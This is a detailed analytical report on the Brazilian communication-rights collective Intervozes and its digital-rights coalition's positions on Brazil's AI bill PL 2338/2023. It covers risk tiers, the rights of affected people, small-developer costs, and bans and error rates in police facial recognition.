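# Intervozes' positions on Brazil's artificial intelligence bill, PL 2338/2023

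## Intervozes, its coalition and the origins of the bill

Intervozes – Coletivo Brasil de Comunicação Social is a Brazilian collective that campaigns for communication rights. PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill) is the main proposal before Brazil's Congress for a general law on artificial intelligence. It would prohibit some uses of AI, attach duties to others and give rights to people affected by AI systems. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. On 1 October 2026 it was still under discussion in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Intervozes has worked on the bill mainly through the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a network of more than 50 digital-rights organisations. Most of the detailed positions on the bill are the network's,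 so identifying Intervozes' own positions takes some care.

### From media ownership to AI

Intervozes has been active since 2003. According to a profile by APC, an international network of groups working on internet rights, it set out to defend communication rights and help build the rules and public policies needed for a more diverse media system. The collective is based in São Paulo and has dozens of members in more than ten states. The philanthropic organisation Luminate, one of its funders, has committed a total of US$400,000 to it.

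Intervozes considers the right to communication violated when people are censored, and also when they have no channel through which to be heard. Silva (2022), in *Por uma outra comunicação?*, studied the texts in which Intervozes presents itself to the public. In them, the collective holds that a society is democratic only when its different voices, opinions, cultures and races have room to express themselves. It calls communication a basic human need and wants to turn it into a public good. It also argues that other human rights suffer where few people have a voice, because people do not get to learn about those rights or claim them. It proposes regulation in the public interest as the remedy, and has continued to prefer binding rules to the goodwill of companies in its later work.

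The companies in question were at first broadcasters. In 2015 Intervozes published *Caminhos para a luta pelo direito à comunicação no Brasil* (Martins, 2015), a booklet on how to fight illegal practices in radio and television. Two years later Intervozes coordinated the Brazilian part of the Media Ownership Monitor, a survey by Reporters Without Borders. The survey mapped 50 outlets and, according to Silva, found that four television networks had more than 71% of the national audience. Brazil had the worst indicators of media plurality among 12 developing countries.

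Intervozes makes much the same complaint about concentrated ownership of digital platforms. In ARTIGO 19's *Carta Conjunta de organizações da sociedade civil brasileira* (2025), nine organisations, including Intervozes, wrote to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights before its rapporteur for freedom of expression visited Brazil. They argued that a few companies had built monopolies over users' data, and that the way these companies choose what each user sees was a deeper problem. The platforms select content that holds users' attention, which gives them more personal data, and the companies use the data to sell targeted content. Harmful posts tend to hold attention well. The organisations said that removing posts afterwards does not stop this cycle, and that removal depends on algorithms that are imprecise and can discriminate.

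This complaint is closely related to AI regulation because it concerns an automated system that makes decisions about people at scale. In the same letter, the nine signatories asked for one specific AI regulation, a ban on facial recognition in public security.

### The coalition and its working group

The Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) brings together varied groups, with 51 member organisations in June 2022 and 53 in August 2025. The later list, in the coalition's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), includes the consumer institute Idec, the community-radio association Amarc Brasil, Transparência Brasil, a hacker club and several university laboratories. Members had campaigned on internet law before AI reached the agenda, taking part in the making of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's basic law on internet use, and the general data protection law, the LGPD.

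An AI working group inside the coalition writes its papers on the bill. By August 2025, for example, the group had prepared two briefings for the Chamber's special committee on AI, one on the bill's list of rights and one on its classification of risks. Both drew on research and on talks with civil society, academics and public bodies. Janaina Spode, the coalition's executive secretary, signed the covering letter, which listed Paula Guedes, the group's consultant, and Fernanda Rodrigues as contacts. It included a request for meetings with deputies and their staff while the group was in Brasília later that month. The coalition had recently run a training course on AI for deputies and their advisers.

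As a member, Intervozes has a share in this output but is not its author. *Chegue Chegando* (2026), a briefing for Intervozes' general assembly that January, reports that the collective contributed to the coalition's strategic planning, actions and decisions during 2025. Intervozes therefore bears some responsibility for the coalition's direction, and it would be odd for it to keep that role while rejecting the common line on AI. But the 53 names under the August 2025 letter are a list of members, not signatures, so they do not prove that every member examined every recommendation, much less that each would have worded it the same way or given it the same weight.

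### What counts as an Intervozes position

Intervozes appears to have published no statement on PL 2338/2023 in its name alone. Such a statement would be the best evidence of its positions, but web and news searches found none, and *Chegue Chegando*, which covers the collective's projects and alliances, does not mention the bill.

This silence may reflect limited capacity rather than indifference. During 2025 the collective won seats on the council that manages Brazil's telecommunications universalisation fund and on a participation committee at the public broadcaster EBC. With a few dozen people, it may have left technical drafting to a shared working group, but this is a guess about its motive and no substitute for a statement from the collective.

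The next best evidence is a text that Intervozes signed by name with a limited number of other organisations, such as the letter of February 2025. Its wording is surely a compromise among the nine signatories, but each organisation had to decide to sign, so the letter is good evidence of what Intervozes thinks about facial recognition and platform power. It is weaker evidence of what Intervozes thinks about any particular article of the AI bill, because the signatories were writing to an international human rights body about freedom of expression in Brazil, not proposing amendments.

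Texts that the coalition issued as a body are by far the most plentiful evidence for Intervozes' own view, but also the weakest. They contain nearly all the detail on risk categories, rights and enforcement. Because Intervozes belongs to the coalition and helps to run it, these demands can be attributed to Intervozes' coalition, but the texts do not quite show that Intervozes itself makes each demand.

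Some texts by people with past ties to Intervozes are not the collective's own. During the Senate negotiations, the left-wing news outlet Brasil de Fato published an article on the bill by Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, who had both sat on Intervozes' board in 2015. They signed it for DiraCom – Direito à Comunicação e Democracia, a separate organisation with its own entry in the coalition's list of members. Similarly, *As iniciativas da sociedade civil para dar rumo democrático às políticas* (Barbosa and Brant, 2010) lists Intervozes as the affiliation of both writers, but by 2024 João Brant was secretary for digital policies in the communication office of Brazil's presidency and spoke for the government.

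Brasil de Fato's *Fórum Nacional pela Democratização da Comunicação realiza 25ª plenária nacional* (2024) lists three speakers for a June 2024 panel on platforms and emerging technologies: Ana Mielke as a coordinator of Intervozes, Brant for the government and Guedes for the coalition's AI working group. Only Mielke, who has since left Intervozes, could speak for the collective there.

### PL 21/2020 and the commission of jurists

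The coalition's work on AI law began with an earlier bill, PL 21/2020. Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from Ceará, filed it in February 2020, arguing that the spread of AI made legislation imperative, and the Chamber later passed it. Industry liked the bill, but much of civil society objected. Yasmin Curzi, a law professor at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio de Janeiro, gives the reasons in *Brazilian Civil Society's Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance*, a case study by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil-society groups. According to Curzi, the bill lacked the accountability and due process needed to govern AI and would have left the industry to regulate itself. A legal analysis by Curzi, Luca Belli and Walter Britto Gaspar, which CIVICUS also cites, found that the bill was vague about risk assessment and oversight or barely addressed them.

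In 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of jurists to draft a complete replacement text (a "substitute") for PL 21/2020, which the Chamber had sent to the Senate, and two other bills, PL 5.051/2019 and PL 872/2021. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, which held public hearings. According to a Senado Federal transcript, speakers on the hearing panel on bias and discrimination included Jamila Venturini of the digital-rights group Derechos Digitales and Silvio Almeida of the Instituto Luiz Gama.

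In its case study, CIVICUS attributes the Senate's hearings to pressure from civil society, including the coalition. That is plausible, but the study relies heavily on Curzi, who belonged to the academic side of the same campaign, and it does not explain the Senate's own reasons. At the time, the coalition praised the consultation but called it a late recognition that the debate had to be open.

The coalition's own contribution, sent by Cynthia Picolo, director of the research laboratory LAPIN, reached the commission on 30 June 2022. In it, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) complained that the Chamber had rushed PL 21/2020 through, then criticised the bill's definition of AI. The bill had borrowed part of a definition from the OECD and added elements such as the capacity to learn to perceive and interpret the external environment. The coalition thought this too broad and too subjective to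 determine which systems the law covers, and even asked whether the law needed a definition at all.

The coalition had a more substantial objection to the bill's liability rule. PL 21/2020 made fault the general rule, so someone harmed by an AI system would have to show that the developer or operator had done something wrong. The coalition considered how this would work in competition law. If pricing software brings a company's prices into line with its rivals' without any manager ordering it to, the managers can say that they neither intended the collusion nor knew of it. With a fairly autonomous system, this may be true, and under a fault rule it could be a good defence. The coalition therefore asked for objective criteria for infringements involving AI, and for limits built into the design of the software. The argument is strong for cartels and dominant firms, but it is not enough to justify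 liability without fault in general, and the coalition directed it at the clause "at least in its current wording".

The coalition wanted to keep some parts of PL 21/2020. It welcomed two provisions, one protecting free competition and the other tying the bill to existing consumer, competition and data protection law. It also defended the clause allowing developers to train AI systems on copyrighted material so long as this did not harm the normal exploitation of the work, which is more surprising given how many of its members work in media and culture. It asked for this clause to be widened to cover images as well as texts.

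The coalition gave the example of Helder Nakaya, an immunologist who used photographs to train an algorithm that identifies a parasite through an ordinary microscope. It argued that if every photograph had needed a licence, the cost and delay would probably have stopped the research. The coalition took this position in 2022, before generative AI had become a mass product. The Senate later took the opposite approach. Under its text, rights holders may forbid the use of their works, and AI companies must pay for what they use.

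The submission then covered risk grading and uses of AI that violate fundamental rights, which became the core of the coalition's later proposals.

### A new bill, and its route through Congress

Pacheco filed the jurists' text as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023, according to the chronology in Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*. The bill's first article listed protecting fundamental rights and ensuring safe and reliable systems among the law's aims. Senado Federal records show that the Senate then handled PL 21/2020 jointly with the new bill, as one of seven companion proposals.

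The coalition quickly backed the new bill. It had launched a petition for participatory and responsible AI regulation in April 2023, and on 14 June, within weeks of the filing, it published a letter of support. In August it published a longer technical note, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), which argued that without regulation AI would reproduce the structural discrimination already present in Brazilian society, and that transparency and diversity had to be included from the design stage. This clearly resembles Intervozes' older argument about who gets heard, though the note is a coalition text.

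Starting over with a Senate bill also shifted the final decision on amendments to the Senate. In Brazil, a bill that one house passes goes to the other for review. If the second house approves it unchanged, it goes to the President to sign or veto. If the second house rejects it, the bill fails. If the second house amends it, the bill returns to the first, which can accept or reject the changes but cannot write new ones.

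PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, so the Senate has the final say on the Chamber's changes, whereas the Chamber would have had the final say on PL 21/2020, which began there. The Senate sent its text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the official record in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). If the deputies weaken a protection, the senators can restore it by rejecting the amendment, but they cannot then add a protection that neither house has passed. The Chamber's leaders therefore have reason to bargain before the vote. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote to seek an agreement with the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*.

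## Sorting AI systems by risk and giving rights to the people affected

The Senate text sets duties for an AI system according to the harm it could do. It prohibits "excessive risk" uses, imposes extra duties on "high risk" ones, and places much lighter requirements on everything else. People affected by high-risk systems also have more rights. Intervozes' coalition supports this design and calls the chapter on rights non-negotiable, but it wants many of the provisions tightened.

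The coalition made these demands jointly, and none comes from Intervozes alone. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), of LAPIN, wrote the coalition's technical note of August 2023, and its credits do not name Intervozes. The note covers the bill as Pacheco filed it, so its article numbers differ from those in the Senate text. The coalition published the two briefings of August 2025 in its own name.

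### The preliminary assessment

Article 12 leaves risk classification to the "AI agent", the bill's term for anyone who develops, distributes or deploys a system. Before releasing or using a system, the agent "may" carry out a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment of the system's risk. Doing so counts as good practice, can help the agent under the bill's rules on penalties, and can speed up its conformity assessment.

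Earlier drafts made this assessment compulsory. Senator Eduardo Gomes, who as rapporteur of the Senate's temporary AI committee drafted the text it voted on, defended the change in his report of 3 December 2024, *Complementação de Voto*, as a way to respect and encourage economic freedom. Senator Mecias de Jesus, in *Emenda Nº*, proposed adding that the assessment was "of a voluntary nature". The Senate text doesn't include those words, but its use of "may" has the same effect. It also still allows sector regulators to waive the assessment, which is unnecessary if the assessment is voluntary.

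In its 2025 briefing on risks, the Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked the Chamber to require every agent to carry out the assessment, replacing the bill's "may" with a duty. Regulators could simplify or waive the assessment for very small companies and startups. The coalition argued that the duty would not affect innovation in any way, because article 1 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. That claim is too strong, because the assessment would fall due at launch, when the exemption ends, so some burden remains. The coalition's redraft also keeps the paragraph that rewards the assessment as good practice, which makes little sense if the assessment is mandatory.

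Still, the coalition is right that if the assessment is voluntary, an agent never has to commit to a classification. A use on the high-risk list is high-risk even if no one has assessed it, but a regulator or a person harmed may be the first to ask whether a particular use is on the list.

### Uses the bill prohibits

Article 13 prohibits uses that pose excessive risk. Public bodies may not use a universal score of people's social behaviour or personality to decide, illegitimately or disproportionately, who has access to goods, services and public policies. The article also bans developing or using autonomous weapons and systems meant to manipulate people into harmful behaviour, exploit their vulnerabilities, predict from their traits or past conduct whether they will commit crimes, or help produce child sexual abuse material. It prohibits real-time remote biometric identification too, but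 with wide exceptions.

This list is longer than the one in the bill as filed, which covered only subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring. Azevedo and colleagues had asked for bans on lethal autonomous systems and on individual crime prediction, and the Senate text includes both. They had also wanted the bill to let the authority prohibit other uses.

Apart from biometrics, the main remaining complaint of the Coalizão Direitos na Rede is that several of the bans begin with the words "with the purpose of". Intention is hard to prove, and the coalition pointed out that a tool that generates abuse images of children would escape the ban if nobody had built it for that purpose. The coalition would prohibit systems that make the production of such material possible, whatever their makers intended. The gap is real, but the proposed wording might ban almost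 any general image generator, since even one with good safeguards can sometimes produce such material. A rule against missing safeguards would fit the problem better, and article 13 already goes partway by requiring developers to take measures against prohibited uses.

Crime prediction also appears twice in the Senate text. Article 13 bans systems that profile people to assess their risk of offending, but article 14 permits administrative authorities to profile individuals to predict offences, listing this use as high-risk. The coalition wants to move the article 14 provision into the ban. It cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, as evidence that such systems reinforce racism. Even a legislator who doubts that evidence has reason to change one of the articles, because otherwise a court will have to decide which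 prevails.

### High-risk uses and the open list

Article 14 lists the high-risk uses. The bill as filed included school admissions, hiring, medical diagnosis, credit scoring and access to essential services, among others. The Senate dropped credit scoring and the large-scale recommendation systems that an earlier draft had included. The coalition wants both back. It argues that credit scoring systems carry a high risk of unfair discrimination and that people need credit to exercise other rights.

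In a 2023 note, the coalition asked for a ban on police analysis of large datasets about crime. Two years later it accepted the practice as high-risk, provided that the police anonymise the data where possible and respect the principles of data protection law. It has become stricter about the courts, and would delete the exception for systems that help only with administrative work, because these too can affect access to justice.

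Articles 15 and 16 allow the SIA, the national system of AI regulation and governance that the bill creates, to add uses to the list in article 14. The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate the SIA, and sector regulators would handle the technical detail in their own markets. A draft of November 2024 required the SIA to weigh the probability and severity of harm, using criteria such as large-scale deployment, harm to people's access to public services and effects on vulnerable groups. Before adding a use, the regulators must allow public participation and analyse the regulatory impact. The affected industries can comment, and the SIA can give them a transition period.

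If the list were closed, a company could launch a dangerous product that nobody had thought of in 2024 without having to meet any of the high-risk duties until Congress passed another law. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025) links the open list to the aim of a durable law that does not depend on any particular technology. Gomes also argued that a closed list would give companies with unlisted uses an unfair advantage over competitors whose equally risky uses were listed, and that this could hurt Brazilian industry too.

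In November 2024, some of the negotiators tried to close the list. Valente and Martins wrote in Brasil de Fato, for DiraCom, that senators and even members of the government were pushing to weaken the bill under pressure from technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry, and that a closed list was one of the proposals gaining support. But the text that Gomes read to the committee on 28 November kept the list open. Valente and Martins were campaigning for a strong law, so their account of their opponents' motives needs some caution, but Gomes' own report five days later confirms the outcome. In it, he insisted on an open list but accepted part of an amendment that obliges regulators to give reasons for each addition.

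On 3 December, Gomes refused to delete risks to information integrity, free expression and the democratic process from the grounds for adding a use to the list. Brasil de Fato reported that month that he then removed them at the opposition's request. The SIA can still extend the list, but it would have a weaker basis for adding systems whose main harm is to public debate, the harm that most concerns Intervozes.

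### Duties and impact assessments

High-risk AI systems are subject to governance duties, including preventing discriminatory bias and making the system's results explainable. The most demanding duty is the algorithmic impact assessment. Gomes' draft defines it as an analysis of a system's impact on fundamental rights, with measures to prevent, reduce and reverse harm and to increase benefits. Senators had already cut what Gomes called excessive requirements from this part of the bill.

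Because the agent has an interest in the result of its own impact assessment, Azevedo and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to check it. They asked that the regulator be able to audit systems regardless of trade secrets, order external audits, and accredit research institutions to examine audit data. An audit could examine how an organisation reviews its automated decisions, bias in the training data, or the accuracy of the results. The note cites Twitter's image-cropping algorithm. Users noticed that it favoured white people over Black people when selecting which part of a picture to show, and independent researchers later confirmed this.

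The note proposed further requirements for public bodies, which would have to publish on their websites what each system does, who supplied it, what it cost, its potential risks and how to contest its use. They would also have to publish the impact assessment for any high-risk system. The Senate text provides for a public database of high-risk systems, which would meet part of this demand.

### What affected people can claim

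Articles 5 and 6 contain the main rights. The last column shows what the coalition asked the Chamber to change in August 2025.

| Right | Systems covered in the Senate text | Change the coalition wants |
|---|---|---|
| To know that one is dealing with AI (art. 5) | All, except those used only for cybersecurity and cyberdefence | Add information on what the system can and cannot do |
| Privacy and data protection (art. 5) | All | Add notice when someone's data serve to train AI, and a right to refuse |
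| Non-discrimination and correction of bias (art. 5) | All | None |
| Explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction (art. 6) | High-risk only | Extend to any system shown to endanger or harm someone |
| Contestation and a request for review (art. 6) | High-risk only | Extend in the same way |
| Human review (art. 6) | High-risk only | Extend to all systems |

The bill as filed gave people a right to an explanation from any AI system, and a right to contest any decision that had legal effects or significantly affected them. In its 2023 note, the Coalizão Direitos na Rede praised this breadth. By 2025 the coalition had accepted that rights should vary with risk, but its proposals would restore much of what the Senate had removed.

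The coalition also objected to two provisions that weaken the rights in high-risk cases. Article 6 makes these rights subject to the "state of the art", which Gomes' draft defines as the reasonable technical means available. The coalition replied that a system is not fit for use if its makers cannot provide even a minimal explanation. This argument is good when the system decides something important about a person. But the coalition kept the same qualification in the article's clause on human review and included it in its own proposed right to human review for all systems, so it seems to accept that technical limits sometimes matter.

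Article 8 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, unless this is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In those cases, the agent must take effective alternative measures. The coalition would instead keep such systems off the market.

### An automated refusal of a public benefit

The bill as filed classed systems that assess eligibility for public assistance as high-risk. Such a system could wrongly deny a woman a benefit by counting someone else's income as part of her household's. The coalition did not include these systems among the uses it asked the Chamber to put back on the high-risk list, so the Senate appears to have left them there.

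Under article 5, she has the right to know that she was dealing with an AI system, and the agency must respect her data protection rights and correct unlawful bias. Because the system is high-risk, the agency must also tell her how to exercise her other rights (article 9). She can ask why the software refused her, and the agency must answer free of charge, in plain language and within a reasonable time (articles 6 and 7). Once she learns about the income figure, she can contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. If that fails, article 11 lets her go to the competent administrative body or to court, alone or as part of a collective action.

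Under the coalition's 2025 changes, she would learn more about the system's limitations, which could alert her that the match might be mistaken. The publication duties in the 2023 note would probably help more, because few people who have just lost an income can investigate the system themselves. With the supplier's name and the impact assessment on the agency's website, a journalist or an advocacy group could find out whether the same error had affected thousands of other applicants.

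The remedy could fail if the agency never assessed the system and denies that it is high-risk. She would then have only the rights in article 5 while she disputes the classification. The coalition's proposal to extend the article 6 rights to any harmful system is meant for this situation, but it applies only if someone shows that the system caused danger or harm. To show this, she may need the explanation that the agency is withholding.

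Even if the agency accepts the classification, the explanation must respect trade secrets, so a supplier could object to disclosing how the matching works. For such cases, Azevedo and colleagues proposed that, at a minimum, the public body disclose the type of algorithm and its input and output variables, and that outside experts audit the system periodically. Human review could also fail, because an official who looks only at the same wrong income figure will probably confirm the refusal. Neither articles 5 to 11 nor the coalition's redraft of them obliges the agency to pay her during the review.

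### Do the duties cost too much?

The best argument against these rules is that they burden small developers. A five-person company that sells eligibility software to town halls would have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, test it for bias, keep records and prepare explanations. Much of this work costs a small company about as much as a large one, but only the large company can spread the cost over many customers. The open list adds uncertainty, because a product that is lightly regulated at launch may be reclassified as high-risk later. If small companies leave the market as a result, large technology companies will gain the kind of concentrated power that Intervozes has opposed for two decades.

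Businesses that only use AI have a related worry. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), a business newspaper, argued that the bill's liability rules could treat a small retailer that hires an AI tool like the developer that trained it. It attributed this warning to two trade associations, ABIACOM and ABES, and predicted that fear of lawsuits would halt innovation. Gomes' report gives some support to the wider concern about legal roles. He rejected amendments that would have let a company change a system's purpose without changing its own legal role, reasoning that a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk.

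The coalition first replies that the bill is proportionate, because the heavier duties fall only on those who create higher risks. The bill also exempts pre-market research, although not testing in real conditions. It makes the preliminary assessment voluntary and requires the authority to consider a company's size when setting the procedure for explanations. Gomes' draft also directs the SIA to create simplified regimes for open standards, for innovation that builds up national technology and for projects of public interest. Companies also have something to gain from a law. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, complained that the lack of specific AI rules was causing legal uncertainty.

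This answer is sufficient for most small developers, whose products are not high-risk, but less so for the company selling to town halls. The coalition would give small companies a lighter preliminary assessment but hold them to the full duties for high-risk products. Otherwise, it argues, large groups could avoid the rules by leaving risky development to small companies and buying them afterwards. The briefing gives no example of a company doing this. A simpler argument is that losing her benefit harms the woman just as much if her town hall bought the software from a startup.

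The simplified regimes might help small suppliers, but at the expense of the people their systems affect. In Gomes' draft, only the relief for open standards excludes high-risk systems. An AI system used to administer benefits could plausibly qualify as a project of public interest and receive lighter duties, even though mistakes in this area are among the most harmful. Valente and Martins warned in Brasil de Fato that such wide categories could leave many systems outside the law's key obligations. Excluding high-risk systems from all three regimes would be safer, and the cost of compliance could be reduced in other ways, such as through standard forms and free guidance from the regulator.

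The cost objection is strongest against the coalition's version of article 8. The coalition would ban a system when human oversight is impossible, which can be defended on safety grounds, but also when oversight takes disproportionate effort. A multinational may routinely manage oversight that would take a startup disproportionate effort. For these cases, the Senate's rule, which requires effective alternative measures, is better for small companies and need not be worse for the people affected, provided regulators check that the alternatives work.

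## Limiting facial recognition and other biometric surveillance

Intervozes' own position on AI is clearest on facial recognition. The collective signed a 2022 open letter calling for a total ban on the technology in public security, and asked for a ban again in the joint letter of February 2025. The Senate text prohibits live facial recognition in public places but makes exceptions for most police work.

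### How a camera produces an alert

Police cameras film everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a database of people the police are looking for. Moreira (2022), in *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, a guide for lawyers, explains that the software issues an alert when the similarity between two faces reaches a set level. An alert therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the faces belong to the same person. Lowering the level helps the police find more of the people they want but also flags more strangers, and raising it has the opposite effect.

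The database can also be wrong. In Rio de Janeiro in 2019, the system calculated a likelihood of more than 70% that a woman sitting on the pavement was a fugitive convicted of homicide. Police took her to the station and released her only when relatives brought her identity document. The woman they were looking for was already in prison, so better face matching would not have corrected the error in the database.

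### The prohibition and its four exceptions

Article 13 of the Senate text prohibits AI systems for remote biometric identification in real time in spaces open to the public. It then allows them for:

- **Criminal investigations and prosecutions.** A judge must authorise the use in advance and give reasons. There must be reasonable signs that the person took part in the offence and no other way to obtain the evidence, and the offence must not belong to the least serious class in Brazilian law.
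- **Searches and emergencies.** Police may look for victims of crime and missing people, or respond to a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety.
- **Offenders caught in the act.** The crime must carry a prison sentence of more than two years, and the police must inform a judge immediately.
- **Fugitives and court orders.** Police may recapture escaped defendants and enforce arrest warrants and restrictive measures ordered by a court.

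Every use must also be proportionate, strictly necessary and open to judicial control, and the responsible official must review what the algorithm inferred.

Only the exception for investigations requires a judge to approve the use of the cameras beforehand. Under the exception for enforcing warrants, a judge has approved one person's arrest, but nobody has to approve scanning the thousands of others who pass the camera. Looking for people with outstanding warrants is the everyday purpose of these networks, so this exception alone could keep most of them running. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede wrote in August 2025 that the exceptions would legalise much of the current use. It also criticised a "normative limbo", because the bill does not give the permitted uses a risk level or say which governance rules apply to them. The police could therefore argue that they don't have to carry out an algorithmic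 impact assessment.

The prohibition in article 13 covers only live identification. In 2021, police held José Domingos Leitão, a bricklayer from Piauí, for three days after an identification institute in the Federal District wrongly matched his face with that of a credit card fraudster. If the institute made the match from stored images, as seems likely, the prohibition would not have protected him.

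### The campaign for a total ban

Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais de reconhecimento* (2022) is the founding text of Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get my face out of your sights"), a national campaign to which the coalition belongs. The open letter is dated 8 March 2022, and the coalition's secretariat emailed it to the Senate's commission of jurists on 20 June. Intervozes is listed among the more than 40 organisations that signed it.

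The signatories mainly argue that constant surveillance treats everyone as guilty and may frighten people away from protests, even when the software identifies people correctly. They say more accurate software would not help, because improving its recognition of Black or trans people would make those groups easier to track.

They asked for five things:

- a ban at every level of government, including on services bought from private companies;
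- an end to existing projects, with redress for people whose rights these had violated;
- published reports on each project's costs, stops, arrests and error rates;
- a refusal by companies, banks and development agencies to supply or fund such projects;
- action by public defenders, prosecutors and the data protection authority, in court if necessary.

The campaign returned to the Senate on 9 May 2024 with a joint submission on the draft that Gomes had presented in April (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2024). The signatories were the campaign, the coalition, the criminal justice network Rede de Justiça Criminal, the criminal law institute IBCCRIM, the group Complexos, and EDHIA, a research group at the federal public defenders' school. Intervozes did not sign by name, so the submission represents its position only through the coalition.

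The submission proposed changes to articles 13, 14 and 15 of the draft. The Senate text later moved live biometric identification into article 13 and high-risk uses into article 14.

| Article of the April 2024 draft | Change requested | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| 13, prohibited uses | Ban development and distribution as well as use | Bans development, but does not mention distribution |
| 13, exploiting vulnerabilities | Cover systems that restrict children's freedom or development, such as facial recognition in schools | Refers to harm to health, safety or other fundamental rights |
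| 13, autonomous weapons | Remove the condition that allowed weapons under meaningful human control | Bans them without that condition |
| 14, live biometric identification | Delete all four exceptions | Keeps all four |
| 15, high-risk uses | Restore a list in the law itself, leaving out biometrics and predictive policing because both should be prohibited | Has a list, which still includes profiling to predict offences |

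The signatories thought the four exceptions would defeat the ban because, under any of them, the cameras would still have to scan everyone to find one person. They added that the exception for offenders caught in the act could greatly increase the number of Brazilians in biometric databases. The bill as filed had also required a specific federal law before the cameras could be used in this way, but the April draft dropped this safeguard.

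Intervozes was right that every exception exposes bystanders, but some expose them more than others. A two-hour search for a kidnapped child at one station is much less intrusive than a permanent network across a city. The Senate text sets no limits on time or place, so it treats both alike. Adding such limits would meet part of the objection without a total ban.

The coalition's August 2025 redraft deletes the exceptions but still prohibits only real-time identification, whereas the letter that Intervozes signed opposed all facial recognition in public security. The redraft also adds the words "for public security purposes", so the prohibition might no longer cover a shopping centre that scanned customers for marketing, as it now appears to.

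The Senate text classes emotion recognition as high-risk, but the coalition wants to ban it in public and semi-open places, except for therapy with informed consent and direct human supervision. The coalition argued that people express feelings differently across cultures and that software cannot read those feelings from facial features alone.

### What the Brazilian evidence measures

The widest survey is *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), by the federal public defender's office (DPU) and CESeC, a security research centre at Candido Mendes University in Rio, with EDHIA and a university research group. It counted 337 active facial recognition projects in public security, with 81 million Brazilians potentially under surveillance. These figures show how far the technology has spread, but not how well it works. CESeC also signed the 2022 letter and EDHIA the 2024 submission, which is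 a reason to read their recommendations with some care but gives little reason to doubt the project count.

The study also reported higher error rates for Black, Indigenous and Asian people than for white people. According to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025), this finding prompted a warning from the European Parliament in 2021. The finding must therefore come from earlier research, not from a new test of Brazilian police cameras.

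In documented cases, facial recognition errors have led police to stop or detain the wrong person. In Salvador in 2020, police stopped a 25-year-old disabled man whom the cameras had confused with a robbery suspect, and his mother said an officer approached with a gun to his head. In April 2025, a camera at a São Paulo health clinic mistook an 80-year-old man for a wanted rapist, and police held him for ten hours. After a similar error at a football stadium in Sergipe, the state's authorities stopped using the system. Moreira notes that everyone in the cases she collected was Black, brown or otherwise non-white. She chose the cases as illustrations, so they cannot be used to estimate how often errors happen or how they divide by race.

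Campaigners' percentages need similar care, because several figures of 90% or more circulate in the debate and they measure different things. The coalition and the campaign issued a joint position in December 2025, available in English as Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025). It refers to a "low hit rate" in Bahia but gives no percentage. In the table below, the UK figure comes from the open letter, the four-state and recent Rio figures from Brasil de Fato, and the rest from Moreira.

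| Place | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| UK police, up to 2018 | 98% | Alerts that pointed to the wrong person |
| Bahia, 2019 | 96% | Alerts, out of 903, that did not lead to an arrest warrant |
| Detroit | 96% | Misidentifications, according to the police chief |
| Four Brazilian states, 2019 | 90% | People arrested, out of 151, who were Black |
| London | 81% | Wrong identifications of suspects, according to University of Essex research |
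| Maracanã stadium, Rio, 2019 | 64% | Wrongful detentions (7 of 11) |
| Rio military police, since 31 December 2023 | 10% | Stops that were false positives |

An error rate "above 90 per cent" could therefore refer to the UK, Bahia or Detroit. Of the three, only the Bahia figure is Brazilian, and it is not strictly an error rate, since some of those alerts may have been correct but come too late for the police to find the person. The figure for the four states gives the racial make-up of the people arrested and doesn't measure how many of them were misidentified. To show that the software itself was biased, researchers would also need to know who walked past the cameras and who was in the database. If the database already reflects racist policing, even a system that made no mistakes would reproduce that pattern.

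### Why most alerts can be false

A system can be right about almost every face and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that cameras scan 1,000,000 faces, that 50 of them belong to wanted people, and that the software wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else:

- false alerts: 999,950 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- true alerts: at most 50
- share of alerts that are true: at most 50 ÷ 1,050 ≈ 4.8%

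More than 95% of the alerts would be false, even though the software would wrongly flag only one in a thousand innocent passers-by, because innocent people vastly outnumber wanted ones. Cutting that error rate to one in ten thousand would still leave about two false alerts for every true one.

An average false-match rate can also hide a racial gap. If half the people in this example were Black and had a false-match rate of 0.15%, and the other half had a rate of 0.05%, there would still be about 1,000 false alerts, but about 750 of them would flag Black people.

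The 10% figure from Rio is compatible with this arithmetic because the police counted stops rather than alerts. If officers dismiss most bad matches before approaching anyone, few stops will be wrong even when most alerts are. The review by an official that article 13 requires could therefore prevent many wrongful stops, provided that officers do not accept matches without checking them.

### The case for the cameras, and the reply

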